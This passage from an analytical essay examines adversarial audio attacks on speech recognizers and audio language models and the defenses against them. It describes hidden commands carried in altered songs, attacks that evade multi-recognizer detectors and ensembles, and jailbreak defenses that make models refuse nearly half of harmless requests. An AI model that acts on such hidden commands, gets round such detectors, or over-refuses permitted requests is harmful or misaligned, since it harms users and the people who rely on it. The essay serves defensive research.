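Knight and Leveson made the stronger case about independence, but their data also show that diversity helps. A majority vote of three programs failed at a rate of 0.00004, about 17 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply a rate of about 0.000001 for the vote, so it failed roughly 40 times as often as independence predicts.

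### Comparing the transcripts of several recognizers

*A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (Zeng, Su and colleagues, 2018) adapts N-version programming to detect attacks on speech recognizers. The detector sends each recording to the recognizer it protects and to one or more other recognizers. It converts the transcripts into phonetic codes, so that words that sound alike count as similar, and scores how closely each of the other transcripts matches the protected recognizer's. A classifier then uses the scores to decide whether the recording is an attack.

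The protected recognizer was an early version of Mozilla's DeepSpeech. The researchers tested the detector on 2,400 ordinary audiobook recordings and 2,400 altered ones that all fooled DeepSpeech.

| Helpers | Accuracy | False alarms | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slightly later DeepSpeech | 99.56% | 0.38% | 0.50% |
| Google's service | 98.92% | 1.71% | 0.46% |
| Amazon's service | 99.71% | 0.25% | 0.34% |
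| All three | 99.88% | 0.04% | 0.21% |

Adding helper recognizers reduced false alarms, unlike in the two-encoder example, probably because the classifier combined the scores instead of requiring every recognizer to agree. The helpers had to be accurate, because detection accuracy fell below 80% with one that often mistranscribed ordinary speech.

The later version of DeepSpeech was nearly as effective an auxiliary recognizer as the unrelated services, even though it shared the earlier version's design. Attacks at the time were so fragile that a small change to the recognizer defeated them. The experiment therefore gives little guidance on how different a second encoder must be to stop a stronger attack.

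No available attack could fool several recognizers at once, so Zeng and colleagues simulated the scores that such an attack would produce. If an attack fooled both the protected recognizer and a helper, their transcripts would agree as closely as they do for ordinary speech. A detector trained only on real attacks caught 99.8% of simulated attacks that fooled one helper, but only 30% to 65% of those that fooled two. Training on simulated attacks helped in some cases, but a detector trained on attacks that fooled one pair of helpers caught as few as 10% of those that fooled another pair.

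A final version, trained on attacks against every pair of helpers, missed only about 2%. But its false-alarm rate was 3.47%, compared with 0.04% for the original detector with three helpers. If 100 of every million recordings were attacks, the original detector would raise about 400 false alarms and the final version about 34,700, so only about one in 350 of the final version's alarms would be real. Both false-alarm rates would probably be higher for everyday speech, which is noisier than audiobooks.

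### An attack on many recognizers

Even the final detector needed at least one recognizer to resist the attack. Zeng and colleagues thought an attack that could fool every recognizer was unlikely in the foreseeable future, but six years later researchers published one that came close to doing so.

*Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) describes songs altered to carry a hidden command. The researchers computed the alterations using several published recognizers at once, without sending trial recordings to the target systems. They tested ten commands on speech services from Microsoft, Tencent, Alibaba and OpenAI. For every command on every service, at least one altered song produced an exact transcript of the command. The attack had the same success on 16 published recognizers, including four sizes of Whisper, and on Apple's Siri and Amazon's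 Alexa when the songs were played to those two assistants through a loudspeaker.

The researchers also tested the detector designed by Zeng and colleagues. It failed to stop any of the ten commands, whether it compared two, three or four recognizers.

This test favored the attacker, who needed only one success among many altered songs. On average, a song fooled a given published recognizer 65% of the time, though the rate for one recognizer was only 16%. If four recognizers each had an independent 65% chance of failing, the chance that a song would fool all four would be 0.65⁴, or about 0.18. With ten songs, the attacker's chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.82¹⁰, or about 0.86. The unsuccessful songs would set off alarms, so a company that blocked a source after the first alarm would do better than the test suggests.

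The attack is also an exception to the earlier finding that a chosen sentence rarely transfers between unrelated encoders, since none of the recognizers used to compute it has a known link to Whisper. The altered songs may retain traces of the spoken command, which could explain the transfer. Volunteers recognized 4% of the commands through a loudspeaker and 23% through headphones after a second hearing. More accurate recognizers also seemed easier to attack. The systems may partly have been detecting real speech that most people missed. If so, replacing one encoder with another that is equally sensitive would not help.

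### Combining weak defenses

Work on images had already given reasons to doubt that several weak defenses make a strong one. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, assumed an attacker who knew exactly how each defense worked, and defeated all three combinations they tested:

- Three separate detectors, any of which could reject an image, raised the size of the change an attacker needed from 0.11 to 0.18. The change was still imperceptible.
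- A general classifier backed by specialists in commonly confused categories required an 81% larger change than a single classifier did.
- Two methods of simplifying an image before classifying it required a 23% larger change than the stronger method alone on handwritten digits. On color photographs, the attack on the combination needed a smaller change than the attack on that method alone.

The detectors shared weaknesses even though different researchers had designed them. An image that fooled one detector also fooled another 18% to 96% of the time, depending on the pair.

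*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) draws the same lesson from newer defenses and describes a simple attack that reduced the accuracy of one ensemble (a group of models whose outputs are combined) to 1.5%. Chen and colleagues found a similar problem with detectors for audio language models when they adapted AudioHijack to evade their best detector.

*ATHENA* (2020) tested ensembles of image classifiers, each trained on pictures transformed in a different way. Two or three classifiers rarely defended against every kind of attack, but a larger, more varied ensemble could compensate for individual weaknesses. Running dozens of small image classifiers may be practical, but running dozens of large audio encoders on every spoken request would be expensive.

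Other researchers have trained the members of an ensemble to have different weaknesses. DVERGE, published in 2020, trains each image classifier to resist the features that mislead the others. TRS, from 2021, discourages classifiers from responding to the same small changes and makes their responses smoother. Both methods reduced the transfer of attacks between classifiers, but apparently nobody has tried them on large audio encoders.

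Audio encoders can also differ in input format. *Enhancing Transferability of Audio Adversarial Example for Both Frequency- and Time-domain* reports that attacks transfer poorly between models that take a waveform and models that take a spectrogram. It also presents an attack that targets both types at once and transfers better. Pairing Whisper with a waveform encoder would therefore probably help against an attacker who knew about only one encoder, and less against an attacker who planned for both.

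### False alarms in audio language models

Current defenses already make audio language models less useful. Feng and colleagues tested two defenses on ten models, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The middle column shows the average result across plain harmful requests and five kinds of attack.

| Defense | Unsafe answers to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
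| None | 24.5% | 17.1% |
| VoiceShield, a separate guard model | 16.5% | 30.7% |
| A defensive instruction to the model | 6.4% | 46.1% |

The instruction prevented about three-quarters of the unsafe answers, but the models then refused nearly half of the harmless requests. The best defensive instruction in Peng and colleagues' study reduced successful attacks by 19.6 percentage points but also made the models less useful. Yang, Qu and colleagues report in *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection* that safety fine-tuning can also cause excessive refusals.

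A company can add a guard without adding much diversity. VoiceShield, for example, is a classifier based on Whisper, so if the product it protects also uses a Whisper encoder, the same altered recording might mislead both. *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Defense with SALMONN-Guard* introduces SALMONN-Guard, which checks speech, other sounds and text together. A company considering any such guard would need to know which encoder it contains.

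### Repairing one encoder for everyone

One advantage of a shared encoder over diverse ones is that a single team can repair it and every company that uses it can adopt the repair.

Christian Schlarmann and colleagues showed in 2024 that this can work for images. They hardened OpenAI's CLIP, which many models use to interpret pictures, and called the result Robust CLIP. For an encoder E and its hardened copy E′, the training minimizes the average over ordinary inputs x of

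max ‖E′(x + δ) − E(x)‖²,

where the maximum covers every change δ up to a fixed size. The hardened encoder thus learns to give an altered picture nearly the same output as the original encoder gave the unaltered one. Its output for ordinary pictures also stays close to the original's, so the researchers could put it into existing models without retraining them. Those models became much harder to attack, at some cost in accuracy on ordinary pictures.

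Apparently nobody has hardened Whisper in this way and tested the result in several companies' audio language models. Feng and colleagues mention one project in which training a complete speech model on attacks made it safer than standard safety training did. But that project improved a single system and did not produce an encoder that others could adopt.

*ALMGuard* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) instead leaves the model's weights unchanged. Feng and colleagues say it adds a small signal to selected pitch bands of the spectrogram, which activates the model's existing safety training but barely affects its understanding of speech. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) describes it differently, as a filter that masks or monitors those bands. Under either description, companies could easily share the method but might not be able to use the same settings, because in the GRM experiments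 the pitch bands that mattered most for jailbreaks differed among four models with related encoders.

A repair protects only the products whose makers install it, and no study seems to have measured how quickly companies adopt improved encoder weights. One example suggests adoption can be slow. OpenAI released Whisper-large-v3 in 2023, but the first MERaLiON model still used large-v2 in 2024. Large-v3 was an ordinary upgrade, however, and companies might install a security repair sooner.

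Fine-tuning would also slow the adoption of a repaired encoder. A company with a frozen encoder could replace the file and retest the product. Most of the Whisper-based systems in the earlier table use fine-tuned copies, so their makers would have to repeat the fine-tuning on the repaired version or harden their own copy.

If products that all use one encoder are divided equally among five, an attack on one encoder reaches 20% of them. Hardening the common encoder instead does as well only if the share of products that install the hardened version, multiplied by the share of attacks it stops, is at least 80%. For example, 90% uptake and 90% effectiveness give 81%. Hardening has the advantage against an attacker who can carry out five attacks, one on each encoder, because dividing the market does not make any of them harder to compute.

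### Four choices for a company

The next table compares four ways a company that uses a public encoder could reduce its risk from an attacker who wants to plant a hidden command. None of the four would do much against a spoken jailbreak that exploits the language model.

| Choice | Main cost | Attack computed on the public encoder | Attack computed on the product's own encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
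| Train a new encoder | Huge amounts of audio and computing power | Usually fails, with exceptions such as the altered songs | Works as well as before |
| Fine-tune the shared encoder | Modest computing power and some new recordings | Sometimes still works | Works as well as before |
| Add an unrelated encoder and require agreement | More computing for every request, and false alarms | Usually fails | Harder, but possible |
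| Harden the common encoder | One expensive project that many companies can share, and some accuracy | Harder if the company installs the repair | Harder |

Training a new encoder costs the most, since it can take millions of hours of audio. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that producing N versions of a program used to cost about N times as much as producing one, but that language models have made extra versions much cheaper. The saving would be smaller for encoders, because much of their cost comes from data and computing power.

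Fine-tuning an existing encoder is far cheaper than training a new one, and Salesforce fine-tuned Whisper to make Whisper-AuT in about a day. But attacks can still transfer between copies that developers have fine-tuned separately, so a company that fine-tunes for accuracy should not assume that its model is also more secure.

A second encoder may need little extra hardware, since encoders such as Voxtral's are much smaller than the language models they feed. When Zeng and colleagues ran two recognizers in parallel on their own computer, the comparison added 0.065 seconds to an average of 8.8 seconds per recording. They warned that using an online service as the second recognizer could cause long delays.

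False alarms are the larger drawback, but a company can limit them by requiring agreement only before risky actions, such as sending money or unlocking a door. In the earlier example with independent encoders, 9.5% of harmless commands were misheard by exactly one encoder. If 2% of commands are risky, the product would ask for confirmation on about 0.2% of all commands. The confirmation should not rely on the same encoder, because an altered recording could also imitate a spoken "yes".

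The best option for a company that cannot afford its own encoder is probably a hardened shared encoder, plus an unrelated second encoder for risky actions. Each covers some of the other's weaknesses, but no experiment has tested the combination in a complete voice product.

### Why companies may buy too little variety

A company pays the full cost of switching encoders, but much of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose two rival assistants share an encoder, and each year there is a 5% chance that somebody exploits a flaw in it and both assistants fail. If users lose $100 million when both fail, because they have no alternative, their expected loss is $5 million a year.

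If one company switches to an unrelated encoder that also has a 5% risk, the probability that both assistants fail in the same year is 0.0025. Even if those failures always coincide, the expected loss from joint failure drops to $250,000 a year, which saves users $4.75 million. The company that switches still has a 5% risk of failure, so it has no financial reason to switch if the new encoder costs an extra $2 million a year, although users would gain more than twice that amount.

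Companies have private incentives both to use different encoders and to share one. A company whose assistant keeps working during a rival's failure may win customers, and attackers may ignore an encoder that few products use. But users of a common encoder can benefit from each other's repairs, and a company that fails alongside all its rivals may receive less blame than one that fails alone.

Companies have a stronger reason to pay for variety inside a product, because it makes their own product safer. They may still spend too little on it, because customers notice false alarms every day but may never experience an attack, and some of the harm from a hidden command can fall on people who are not customers.

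### Disclosure and joint testing

Disclosure could give companies a reason to use different encoders. A hospital that wants a backup for its voice assistant would prefer one with an unrelated encoder, but it usually cannot find out which products qualify. A useful disclosure would include the encoder's name, the models it was derived from, and whether the company had fine-tuned it. Companies that offered a different encoder could then charge extra for it.

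Attackers could use the same information to learn which public encoder to download. To reduce that risk, companies could report their encoders confidentially to an independent tester, who would publish only which pairs of products share one. Attackers could still infer from the pairs that an attack on one product might work on the other, but they would not learn which encoder to study.

Joint testing would measure the overlap in failures directly, by playing the same recordings to every product and counting how often each pair failed together. If two products each fail on 10% of recordings, a tester using 1,000 recordings should find about 10 joint failures if the failures are independent and 55 if their correlation is 0.5, a difference too large to be chance. For products that fail on only 0.1% of recordings, the tester would need far more recordings. With 100,000, the expected number of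 joint failures is about 0.1 under independence and 50 with the same correlation.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no practical experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent in software that must almost never fail.

Tests with ordinary recordings would also miss weaknesses that only an attacker would trigger. The tester should include recordings altered to attack the most widely used public encoders, keep those recordings secret, and give the companies time to repair their products before it publishes the results.
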